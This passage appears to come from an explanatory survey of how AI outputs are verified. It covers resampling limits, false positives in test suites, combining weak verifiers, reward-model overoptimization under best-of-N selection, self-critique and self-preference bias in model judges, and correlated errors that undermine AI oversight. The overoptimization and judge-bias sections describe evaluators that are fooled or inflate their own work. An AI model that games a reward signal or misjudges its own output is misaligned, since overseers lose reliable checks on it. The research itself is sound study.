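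Coverage can also include lucky guesses. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, got 0.27% of its attempts at MATH problems right, but its coverage with 10,000 attempts was 57%. Some of that coverage probably comes from guessing, since attempts are marked only on the final answer. But Brown and colleagues checked by hand the reasoning behind 105 correct answers that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave to GSM8K's school math problems. Over 90% of the solutions were sound, including most of those to problems the model rarely solved, so an evaluator could use the reasoning as evidence when judging the answers.

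Uneven difficulty also distorts forecasts of coverage. If each attempt at a problem has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeds in 27% of its attempts at the MATH problems. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would reach a coverage of 96%. Iyengar calculated from the same data that the real figure is 61%. It is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

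### How false positives limit resampling

If the verifier never accepts a wrong answer, more attempts can only help. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied what happens when the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers. They used HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises whose tests miss many errors. They took the original tests as the verifier and used a much larger set, HumanEval+, to decide whether a program was correct. One exercise asks for the positive numbers in a list. One incorrect program also cut off everything after the decimal point, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

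Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often, which limits how much resampling can help them. If a strong model's first attempt is right more often than a weak model's accepted attempts, no number of samples will let the weak model match it. For this reason, several of the models that Stroebl and colleagues tested fell short of a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited samples.

The term "false positive rate" has two meanings here. Stroebl and colleagues mostly use it for the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is 1 minus precision. Iyengar measured the rate as defined above, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, and found that it rises with model ability, from 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication, but the two quantities move in opposite directions as ability rises.

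Both findings can be true. A strong model makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them pass the tests, presumably because they are subtler. Suppose the tests accept every correct program. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and the tests' false positive rate on its programs is 1.5%, then 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 85% of the time and the false positive rate is 31%, only 5% are wrong.

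This also means that an evaluator's error rates don't carry over from one generator to another. Adjusting the threshold can fix the problem for evaluators that give scores, but not for test suites that return only pass or fail, because they have no threshold to adjust. Iyengar compared wrong answers from a large and a small Llama model under 19 reward models. At a fixed threshold, the large model's wrong answers passed more often than the small model's under 16 of the 19. When Iyengar set the threshold separately for each generator, so that 90% of its right answers passed, the large model's wrong answers passed more often under only 9.

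Stroebl and colleagues also asked when a system should stop trying. They describe Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+ with a simple model. On 58% of the tasks, 87% of its attempts are right. On the other 42%, only 13% are. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. From these numbers we can work out what each further attempt adds, as a share of all tasks:

| Attempt | Tasks that end with a right program | Tasks that end with a wrong program |
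|---|---|---|
| First | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| Second | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| Third | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Fourth | 1.6% | 2.5% |

By the third attempt, almost all the easy tasks are finished. The remaining tasks are mostly hard ones, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong than right. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the system should give up after two attempts. With no limit on attempts, it would end with a right program on 72% of tasks, whereas applying the formula to average accuracy gives 84%.

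Stroebl and colleagues drew 200 samples per task. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared. The best limit depends heavily on the model and the penalty. For Code Llama, the share of wrong programs rose only slowly with more attempts, so the best limit was much higher when the penalty was low.

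### Combining weak verifiers

Combining several verifiers that each have a low ratio of TPR to FPR can produce a high ratio. If their errors are independent, the ratios multiply. Five verifiers that each have a ratio of 3 have a joint ratio of 243 when they all accept, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into better than 2 to 1.

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, built a system on this principle, called Weaver. It combines up to 33 reward models and language-model judges, and gives more weight to the accurate ones. The difficulty is finding out which ones are accurate without a large set of marked answers. Weaver does this in four steps:

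1. Convert every verifier's score into a yes-or-no vote, and drop the verifiers that look unreliable.
2. Estimate the overall share of right answers from a small marked sample, about 1% of the questions.
3. Record how often each verifier says yes and how often each pair of verifiers agrees. Find the TPRs and FPRs that best explain these figures.
4. Use Bayes' rule to turn the votes on each candidate into a probability that it is right, and return the candidate with the highest probability.

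The third step works because accurate verifiers tend to agree. Three verifiers have six unknown error rates. Their three individual acceptance rates and the three rates at which each pair accepts the same answer give six equations, and each extra verifier adds more equations than unknowns. The calculation assumes that verifiers err independently among right answers and among wrong answers. This is only roughly true. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong MATH-500 answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

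Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested Weaver on four sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions, with 100 answers to each question from Llama 3.3 70B. The averages were:

| Method | Right answers |
|---|---|
| First answer only | 68.4% |
| Plain average of ten highly ranked reward models | 69.1% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| Highest-ranked single reward model | 72.7% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
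| Perfect selection (coverage) | 91.9% |

Weaver closed almost four fifths of the gap between majority vote and perfect selection. Averaging ten reward models without weights did worse than using the best-ranked one alone, so the gain didn't come from having more verifiers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also explored fitting the model separately for easy and hard questions, which they sorted by the observed ratio of right to wrong answers. Anyone without answers already marked right or wrong would have to estimate that ratio.

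The result may not hold for every set of questions. Iyengar used the scores that Saad-Falcon and colleagues had released to choose among an earlier Llama model's answers. This got 86 to 93% right on MATH-500, but about 43% on 646 GPQA questions, less than the 46 to 49% from a single judge call. Saad-Falcon and colleagues reported 72.1% on GPQA Diamond. The two GPQA figures don't contradict each other, because they come from different generators and different selections of GPQA questions, but a gap of 29 points is a good reason to test a combined verifier on one's own questions first. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also report that Weaver does poorly on very hard sets, where right answers are rare.

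### Choosing the highest score

Many evaluators give a score instead of a verdict, and best-of-*N* needs a score. Suppose that quality also comes in degrees, and that score and true quality are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and the relation between them is linear apart from random noise) with correlation ρ. Then the expected gain from best-of-*N* is exactly ρ times the gain from a perfect evaluator.

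Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, give a short proof. Under these assumptions, the quality *Q* of any candidate can be written in terms of its score *S*:

*Q* = ρ*S* + √(1 − ρ²) *Z*

Here *Z* is noise that is independent of all the scores. The system chooses by score alone, so the noise in the chosen candidate still averages zero, and the candidate's expected quality is ρ times the expected highest score. A perfect evaluator would choose the highest-quality candidate, whose expected quality equals the expected highest score.

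For example, the best of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. An evaluator with a correlation of ρ = 0.5 gets half of that, about 1.25. A perfect evaluator needs only six candidates to do as well. A noisy evaluator needs many more because the expected maximum grows so slowly, roughly as √(2 ln *N*). For very large *N*, it needs *N*<sup>1/ρ²</sup> candidates to match a perfect evaluator with *N*. This formula gives too high a number at ordinary sizes, such as 1,296 candidates in the example, where a little over 100 are enough.

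The rule is a poor guide to actual evaluators. In one of Reddy M and Karmakar's simulations, an evaluator with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved 32% of the perfect gain with 4,096 candidates. Language-model judges of code had a correlation of about 0.12 with the results of real tests, yet achieved 74% of the perfect gain with 32 candidates. Correlation measures how well an evaluator's scores track quality across all candidates, while the gain from best-of-*N* depends on how reliable the evaluator is among the candidates it scores highest. A judge can rank mediocre programs almost at random and still recognize excellent ones, or rank mediocre programs well and fail to recognize excellent ones.

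### When more selection makes answers worse

In the normal model, a noisy score slows progress but never reverses it. In practice, true quality can fall, as it did when Cobbe and colleagues used their verifier to choose among more than about 400 candidates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this decline systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

Doing so with human ratings would have cost too much, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and selected answers with the smaller models. As *n*, the number of candidates, went up, the true score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's own score kept rising. The true score followed this formula closely:

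*R* = *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* = √(ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*)

The quantity *d* measures how far selection has moved the system's answers away from the generator's usual ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constants α and β depend on the evaluator. The true score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at *d* = α/β. If the peak were at *d* = 2, for instance, the best number of candidates would be about 150. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The true score peaked higher with larger evaluators and with those trained on more data.

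They also point out that ordinary noise can't explain the fall. If the evaluator's errors were normally distributed and independent of quality, a higher score would always mean higher expected quality. So something must go wrong specifically among the highest scores.

A made-up example shows how little it takes. Suppose an evaluator scores 999 candidates in 1,000 perfectly. The remaining one has a flaw that earns it a score above all the others, although its quality is one standard deviation below average. The correlation between score and quality is still 0.98. The expected quality of the chosen candidate, in standard deviations above the average, is:

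| Candidates | Perfect evaluator | Evaluator with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.51 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.17 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.56 |
| 5,000 | 3.68 | −0.97 |

The flawed kind of candidate is almost never present among ten candidates but almost always present among 5,000, and the evaluator always picks it when it is there. A test on a few hundred random candidates could easily miss the flaw. Selecting from many candidates is enough to expose it, even if nobody is trying to fool the evaluator.

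Quality doesn't always fall when a weak evaluator chooses from more candidates. Reddy M and Karmakar had a system search for short programs, and compared choosing programs by running them with choosing them by a crude learned score based on which operations they contained. In a small domain with six operations, running the programs raised true quality from 0.08 to 0.83 with 2,048 candidates. With the learned score, quality peaked at around 512 candidates and then dropped to 0.10. In a much larger domain, with about ten billion possible programs, quality under the learned score levelled off instead of falling.

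More training data for the evaluator raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on the gain from any selection method that learns from *M* comparisons between pairs of answers. In their model, the quality of answers follows a bell curve, and the limit grows roughly as the square root of log *M* or of *K*, whichever is smaller. *K* is the permitted divergence from the generator's usual answers, which Gao and colleagues call *d*². The log *M* term arises because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers and provide no information about the quality of any others. On average, the selector can't do better than the best of those 2*M*, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws increases.

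Aouad and colleagues then tested the formula on real language models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true scores, and they trained evaluators with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on *M* comparisons, with *M* ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each evaluator, they found the number of candidates, up to 8,192, at which true quality peaked. The square root of log *M* accounted for 95 to 99% of the variation in the height of the peak. For the smallest evaluator, plain log *M* fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain. Either way, returns diminish steeply. Under the square-root formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the gain by only 41%.

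## Can a model judge its own work?

The simplest choice of evaluator is the model that wrote the answer, but it reviews its mistakes with the same knowledge that produced them, and often in the same conversation. Since 2023, researchers have tried to measure how much harm this does and how much of that harm system designers can avoid.

### The self-critique loop

Self-Refine, the 2023 method by Madaan and colleagues, works in four steps:

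1. A first prompt asks the model for a draft.
2. A second prompt asks it to criticise the draft.
3. A third prompt gives it the draft and the criticism, and asks for a new version.
4. The second and third steps repeat until the criticism finds nothing to fix or the rounds run out.

No outside information enters this loop, so a mistaken criticism can let a wrong draft through or spoil a right one. Let *p* be the share of drafts that are right, *r* the share of wrong drafts that revision repairs, and *s* the share of right drafts that it spoils. After one round of revision, the accuracy is:

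*p* + (1 − *p*)*r* − *ps*

If 80% of drafts are right, and revision repairs a quarter of the wrong ones but spoils a tenth of the right ones, accuracy falls to 77%. Revision helps only if *r*/*s* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of drafts that are right, *r* is the share of wrong drafts that revision repairs, and *s* is the share of right drafts that it spoils. That threshold is 4 for a model that is right 80% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time, so a more accurate generator needs a more reliable critic.

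### Why the early successes misled

Later in 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues responded to Self-Refine's good results with *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They had versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 review their own answers to school mathematics, common-sense and factual questions, with no outside feedback. Accuracy did not improve, and in some cases it fell.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed work up to May 2024 and explained much of the conflict. Some of the successful studies had used the answer key. RCI, a method for operating a computer, revised an answer only if the key showed that it was wrong, so it could never make a right answer wrong. This sets *s* to zero, and the 80% in the example rises to 85% instead of falling to 77%. With such a signal, even random guessing would eventually reach the right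 option on a multiple-choice question.

Other studies started from needlessly weak drafts. Kamoi and colleagues report that some of the first-draft prompts in Self-Refine contained instructions or examples that did not fit the task, including examples with wrong labels, while the revision prompts were sound. Studies on removing offensive content often asked for inoffensive text only at the revision stage. A better first prompt might have achieved much of the improvement.

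Kamoi and colleagues found no convincing case in which a model improved its best first answer just by prompting itself, except on tasks that are unusually easy to check. For example, a model that has listed politicians born in New York can check the names one at a time. Models revised well when a search engine or a code interpreter supplied reliable feedback, so their weakness was in producing criticism rather than acting on it.

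There are at least three reasons why a model might approve its own wrong answer:

- **Anchoring:** it treats what it has already written in the conversation as settled.
- **Style:** it recognises its own way of writing, or simply finds it familiar, and rates such text higher wherever it appears.
- **Missing knowledge:** it doesn't know enough to see the error, whoever made it.

A fresh conversation can only cure anchoring, because the style of the text and the knowledge in the weights stay the same.

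### One error in two places

Ken Tsui, an independent researcher, designed *Self-Correction Bench* to separate errors that a model cannot fix from errors that it can fix but leaves alone. Each item has a question and a wrong answer. In the external version, the wrong answer is part of the user's message. In the internal version, the software writes it into the model's own turn, as if the model had just produced it, and the model continues from there. The wording is otherwise identical.

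The easiest 286 items are questions such as 1 + 1, with the answer 3. Another 1,313 are solutions to school mathematics problems into which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake, and the last 448 contain genuine mistakes by language models on harder problems. A model succeeds on an item if it ends up with the right answer. Tsui defines the *blind spot* as:

blind spot = 1 − internal accuracy / external accuracy

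On the school problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 1.9% of the time when it was in the model's own turn. Its blind spot was therefore 97%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 non-reasoning models. Claude Sonnet 4, which Tsui tested separately, had a blind spot of 41%, while models trained to reason at length had little or none.

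The 64.5% may not apply to self-critique, because the internal version of the test never asks the model to check anything. After "The answer is 3", a model can end its turn, whereas a user's message always calls for a reply. The test measures how often models fail to correct themselves unprompted, and they might do better if asked to review their answers.

Tsui found that adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Accuracy on the school problems rose from 18% to 80%, close to the 88% in the external version. The models evidently already had the knowledge to fix most of these errors. But every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the results measure *r* in the revision formula but not *s*, and they can't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

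Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In five collections of ordinary training conversations, the median example contains no words like "Wait" or "However". In two large collections written by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170. Further training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections cut its blind spot by 76%.

Tsui also found that the numbers the network computes while reading an error differ consistently between the internal and external versions. Subtracting the average difference raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on internal errors in school problems from 2% to as much as 31%, while a random change of the same size had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the model's handling of an error depends on whose turn it appears in. "Wait" hardly shifts the numbers in this direction, so it must work mostly in some other way. Petrova and Vejsiu (2026),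 in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose that the network amplifies its own errors as it generates, but they acknowledge that their formula for when "Wait" works is empty for exactly the models that should have the blind spot.

### Asking for a verdict

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write patches for real software bugs and rate how correct each patch was. The models gave the rating in the same reply as the patch, in the next turn of the conversation, or in a fresh conversation where the user presented the patch. The projects' own tests then showed which patches worked.

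When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh conversation, it rated a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen failing one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when it was asked for the rating in the turn after it wrote the patch, and to 89% when it gave the rating in the same reply as the patch. In both cases, ratings rose mainly for failing patches, which are the ones an evaluator has to catch.

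The layout of the conversation alone could not explain the drop. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, it did equally well whether a patch appeared in the user's message or in Claude's own turn. In tests with several pairs of models, ratings were inflated mainly when a model rated its own work. In a related test on insecure code, telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the patch typically changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten. For the most part, ratings were inflated only when the model had produced the work and the work appeared in the model's own turn. This fits anchoring better than a general preference for its own style, because the same patch lost its advantage in a fresh conversation.

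### A fresh conversation or a second look?

Song's *Cross-Context Review*, first released in March 2026, tested a fresh conversation as a remedy. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean: ten Python programs, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each piece then received five planted errors, 150 in all. One error, for example, made a program that counts working days include Saturdays.

Claude reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 reviews. Two of the conditions were controls. In one, Claude repeated the review in the original conversation, to test whether looking twice is enough. In the other, it reviewed the piece in a fresh conversation that included the user's original request, to test whether knowing the purpose helps.

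| Review | What the reviewer sees | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Second self-review | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Fresh, with the request | The request and the piece | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Fresh | The piece only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |

Precision here is the share of reported problems that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the review found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, calculated for each review and then averaged.

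The fresh review clearly beat the second self-review (*p* = 0.004). Its 1.5-point lead over the first self-review could easily be chance (*p* = 0.26), and its lead over the fresh review with the request was also uncertain (*p* = 0.057).

The original version of the paper made a stronger claim, based on only the first of three runs. The fresh review scored 37.2% in that run, but 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two. Song later corrected the claim and also excluded one self-review run, because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that saved the results. With that run included, the fresh review's lead over self-review would have been significant.

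Reviewing again in the same conversation produced more false alarms and no gain, so a second look does not explain why the fresh review did better than the repeated one. But the fresh reviewer also looks only once, so the fairest test of context is to compare it with the first self-review, and that comparison shows no reliable benefit. The results support the narrower advice that anyone who wants a second review should run it in a new conversation.

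A second fresh review may add little. In Song's follow-up analysis, the best pair of fresh reviews together found 64 of the 150 planted errors, only eight more than the better of the two found alone. Changing the conversation also didn't visibly change which errors Claude found. Of all the errors found by either a fresh review or a self-review, both found 60% on average, compared with 52% for two fresh reviews and 62% for two self-reviews.

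The experiment has several weaknesses. The fresh reviews were in English and the self-reviews in Korean, but the scoring program matched keywords against Korean descriptions, which may have lowered the fresh reviews' scores. The program also counted real faults as false alarms if they had not been planted. More importantly for the question of anchoring, the errors were planted in separate sessions, so the original conversation presumably contained no faulty reasoning in their favour and gave the self-reviewer little to anchor on. In Khullar and colleagues' experiment, the failing patches came from the model's own attempt to solve the problem, which may be why a fresh conversation helped more there.

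### Do models favour their own text?

A fresh conversation would not help if a model favours its own writing style. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported such a preference in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). GPT-4 could recognise its own summaries of news articles, and the better a model recognised its own text, the more it favoured that text.

However, a model that writes the best summaries should prefer them, so later tests correct for the quality of the answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) takes the score a judge gives its own answer and subtracts a reference score for the same answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank a model gives its own answer to a medical question with the average rank from outside judges.

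Both can still show bias when a model is only unable to tell good answers from bad. Suppose outside judges rank a model's answer last of five. If the model ranks the five at random, it will place its own answer third on average. This would count as a two-place preference for its own answer, although the model has no preference.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, measured how much of the reported bias is confusion of this kind. They took cases in which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and recorded the probability that the judge chose its own anyway. They then replaced the judge's answer with an equally bad one from another model and asked again. If *s* is the probability of choosing the worse answer, then:

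self-preference = *s*(own worse answer) − *s*(another model's worse answer)

Llama-3.1-70B chose its own wrong solutions to MATH-500 problems 28% of the time, but it chose other models' wrong solutions 30% of the time, so the first figure alone doesn't show a bias toward its own work. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured remained after the rate for other models' wrong solutions was subtracted.

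The effect reversed on news summaries like those in the 2024 study. GPT-4 chose its own inferior summary 47 to 49% of the time, which is about chance, and other models' inferior summaries 67 to 70% of the time. GPT-5 determined which summaries were inferior, so this result depends on its judgments.

Some self-preference remained after the control. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, it rose steadily with size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 3 points at 3 billion parameters to 19 points at 72 billion. The largest model had only 50 wrong answers to test, but the trend is a worrying sign that better models may not judge themselves more fairly. Asking the judges to reason step by step did not reliably reduce self-preference.

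Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the test using only answers from other models that matched the judge's own wrong answer, and got similar but noisier results. A shared false belief therefore doesn't explain the remaining self-preference. It could come from style or from a form of argument that makes the model favor an answer, and the experiment can't separate the two.

### Errors a model cannot see

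Planted errors make the test easier, because they need not be errors the model would make. Tsui therefore also collected mistakes made by three small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and showed each model its own mistakes in the user's message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3 to 10.8% of cases. Excluding the hardest mathematics problems raised the rates on one of the two test sets, but only to between 10 and 13%.

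These rates show that the models could have fixed at least 4 to 11% of their own mistakes. They don't measure blind spots, because the collection contains only errors that the models had left uncorrected, so internal accuracy is zero by construction and the formula would always give 100%. Why the models failed to fix the rest is unclear, but they probably lacked the knowledge or ability, since presenting the error as someone else's did not help. The test is also harder than a verifier's task, because the models had to find the right answer rather than just reject the wrong one.

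An early draft of Song's own paper shows that a fresh session can catch contradictions within a text but miss errors that can only be checked against outside sources. One Claude session wrote the draft, and a second, fresh session found 15 errors, including numbers in the summary that contradicted the tables. The second session missed wrong or invented author names in 7 of the 15 bibliography entries, which a later session found by concentrating on the references. Song suggests that models tend to accept citations because they can't verify them without outside tools.

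## Does it help if the evaluator is a different model?

A model that makes an error because it lacks some knowledge will still lack it in a fresh conversation. A different model might have the knowledge and catch the error, but only if it doesn't make the same mistake.

### Checking oneself, relatives and strangers

Lu and colleagues tested this with 37 open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models come from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 lines. Sixteen are base models and 21 had further training. The nine benchmarks cover three kinds of task:

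- mathematics: GSM8K's school problems and AIME, a competition for strong high-school students;
- small puzzles generated by a program: 3SAT with at most eight variables, Sudoku grids with 12 empty cells, and products of 4 by 4 matrices;
- knowledge: common sense, the difficult science questions of GPQA, and exam questions in the sciences and social sciences.

Each verifier read a problem and a proposed answer, wrote out its reasoning, and ended with "correct" or "incorrect". Lu and colleagues then compared verifier gain when models checked their own answers, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from other families.

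Because verifier gain assumes unlimited attempts, they first checked it against real rejection sampling. They took the three smallest further-trained models from each line and tested each of the 12 as a verifier for all 12, including itself, giving 144 pairs. The predicted gains tracked the actual improvements, more closely with ten attempts than with three. A designer can therefore compare verifiers using one round of verdicts, without running the full loop for each.

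Self-verification gave the smallest gains, and cross-family verification gave the largest. Better solvers were more accurate verifiers on average. However, they accepted a larger share of wrong answers than weaker solvers did when the answers came from themselves or related models, and a slightly smaller share when the answers came from other families.

Training in reasoning widened the difference between the gain from self-verification and the gain from verifying other families' answers. It raised average solving accuracy by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. In both families, the trained models rejected fewer right answers than their base versions but accepted more of their own wrong ones, and the gain from self-verification fell. The gain from verifying other families' answers rose, especially for Qwen3.

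Lu and colleagues suspect that Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gain so little from verifying themselves because they already check their work while solving. If a model has already fixed the errors it can catch, a second check will find few others. The evidence is a search for words like "wait" and "reconsider", which shows that the models check their work but not that the checks succeed. Self-checking also doesn't explain why the cross-family gains rose. They may have risen simply because the trained models can solve more of the problems that other models fail.

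GSM8K, AIME, 3SAT and Sudoku gained the most, while knowledge questions and matrix products gained less. Tasks that were easier to solve gained more from an outside verifier, but the gain from self-verification had no clear relation to difficulty.

I'd be cautious about attributing the gap between the three groups to family, though, because the groups contain different generators. A strong model that verifies its own answers can add little, since most of them are already right. The same model can add far more when it verifies other families, because those generators are often much weaker. Some cross-family advantage would therefore appear even if family made no difference. A cleaner test would keep the generator fixed and change only the verifier.

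### Similar solutions

Lu and colleagues also measured similarity directly, using the same 12 models. They ran every solution through an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector. Texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They averaged it over all problems to get one similarity score for each pair of models, covering 24 pairs within families and 108 across families.

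Verifiers accepted more of a generator's wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike, both within and across model families. Across families, the verifier gain also fell as similarity rose, but within families the gains were too small to show a clear trend. A second measure of similarity, the probability that the verifier assigns to the generator's text, gave the same result across families.

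There are two plausible reasons. The verifier may make the same mistake as the solver, so a model that would itself subtract 35 twice in the gem problem may miss that error in another model's solution. Or the verifier may be more likely to accept familiar reasoning, which is the explanation Lu and colleagues prefer. Their data can't distinguish between the two because they didn't vary the similarity between models while holding their other properties constant. The score also combines correct and incorrect solutions, so it partly reflects how often both models succeed.

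The study has other limits. The 12 models in the similarity and resampling tests have at most 14 billion parameters, and none of the 37 is a commercial frontier model. All the tasks are single questions with known answers, so the results may not carry over to agents that work over many turns and receive feedback. Some of the "cross-family" pairs are also fairly closely related, because the DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its R1 model.

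### What shared errors cost

The cost of shared errors is easiest to see with two verifiers that must both accept a candidate. Take the earlier example, in which the generator is right 40% of the time and one verifier gives a precision of 0.667, and add a second verifier with the same error rates. If the two err independently, both accept 81% of the right candidates and 9% of the wrong ones, and precision rises to

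0.4 × 0.81 / (0.4 × 0.81 + 0.6 × 0.09) = 0.857

If they make identical errors, the second verifier never changes a verdict and precision stays at 0.667.

Real pairs fall in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. Let *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> be the two false positive rates and ρ the correlation between the verifiers' errors on wrong candidates. The share of wrong candidates that both accept is:

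*f*<sub>1</sub>*f*<sub>2</sub> + ρ √(*f*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *f*<sub>1</sub>) *f*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *f*<sub>2</sub>))

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. In the example the sum is 0.09 + 0.21ρ. If we assume the same correlation among right candidates, 1,000 candidates come out like this:

| Correlation of errors | Right candidates accepted (of 400) | Wrong candidates accepted (of 600) | Precision |
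|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 324 | 54 | 85.7% |
| 0.26 | 333 | 87 | 79.3% |
| 0.36 | 337 | 99 | 77.2% |
| 1 | 360 | 180 | 66.7% |

The two middle rows use correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured, 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. With these correlations, the second verifier adds about 11 points of precision if it comes from the same family and about 13 if it comes from a different one. The second verifier's accuracy can matter more than its family. If it comes from the same family (correlation 0.36) but accepts only 20% of wrong candidates instead of 30%, precision reaches 81.7%.

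### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same option when both answered a multiple-choice question wrong. On a public leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong options. On another with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

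These figures affect how often an evaluator accepts wrong answers if it answers the question itself and accepts any candidate that matches. Suppose it fails half of the questions that the generator got wrong, and picks the same wrong option as the generator in 60% of those cases. It then accepts 30% of the generator's wrong answers. If it chose among the wrong options at random, it would accept 17%. Kim and colleagues simulated judges of this kind and found that each one overrated models weaker than itself, particularly those from its own developer. Each also underrated stronger models, because it rejected their right answers to questions it had got wrong.

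The factors that predicted agreement on wrong answers differed in strength between the leaderboards. On the first, sharing a developer raised the agreement rate by only 2 percentage points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often. On the second, sharing both a developer and a base architecture added about 14 points, and the same increase in accuracy added 5. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, but the two models gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

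Random choice is a weak baseline because people who write multiple-choice questions try to include tempting wrong options. Answer keys also contain mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 exam questions that all 37 of its models got wrong according to the answer key. On one question, all 37 chose the same option, and on six others, 36 did. The study traced this kind of agreement to flaws in the test, so at least some of these shared answers should not count as errors.

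Capable models appear to overlap more. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that corrects for the fact that two accurate models will agree often anyway:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option if each draws one according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement is the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would show. For example, if two models each put 80% on the right one of four options and spread the rest evenly, their expected agreement is 65%. If their observed agreement is 80%, their similarity is 0.42. Among 130 models, similarity to models from other developers rose with accuracy, and question difficulty accounted for little of the rise.

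Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark the free-text answers of 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. For all nine judges, models more similar to the judge received higher marks, even after correcting for accuracy. Goel and colleagues note that this is a correlation. Establishing a cause would require making a model less similar to another without making it worse, and nobody has a good method for that.

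### How much a new family buys

Choosing an evaluator from another developer is the usual remedy, and three studies from 2026 suggest that it buys less than one would hope.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. From the average correlation between two judges' errors, 0.391, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

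effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

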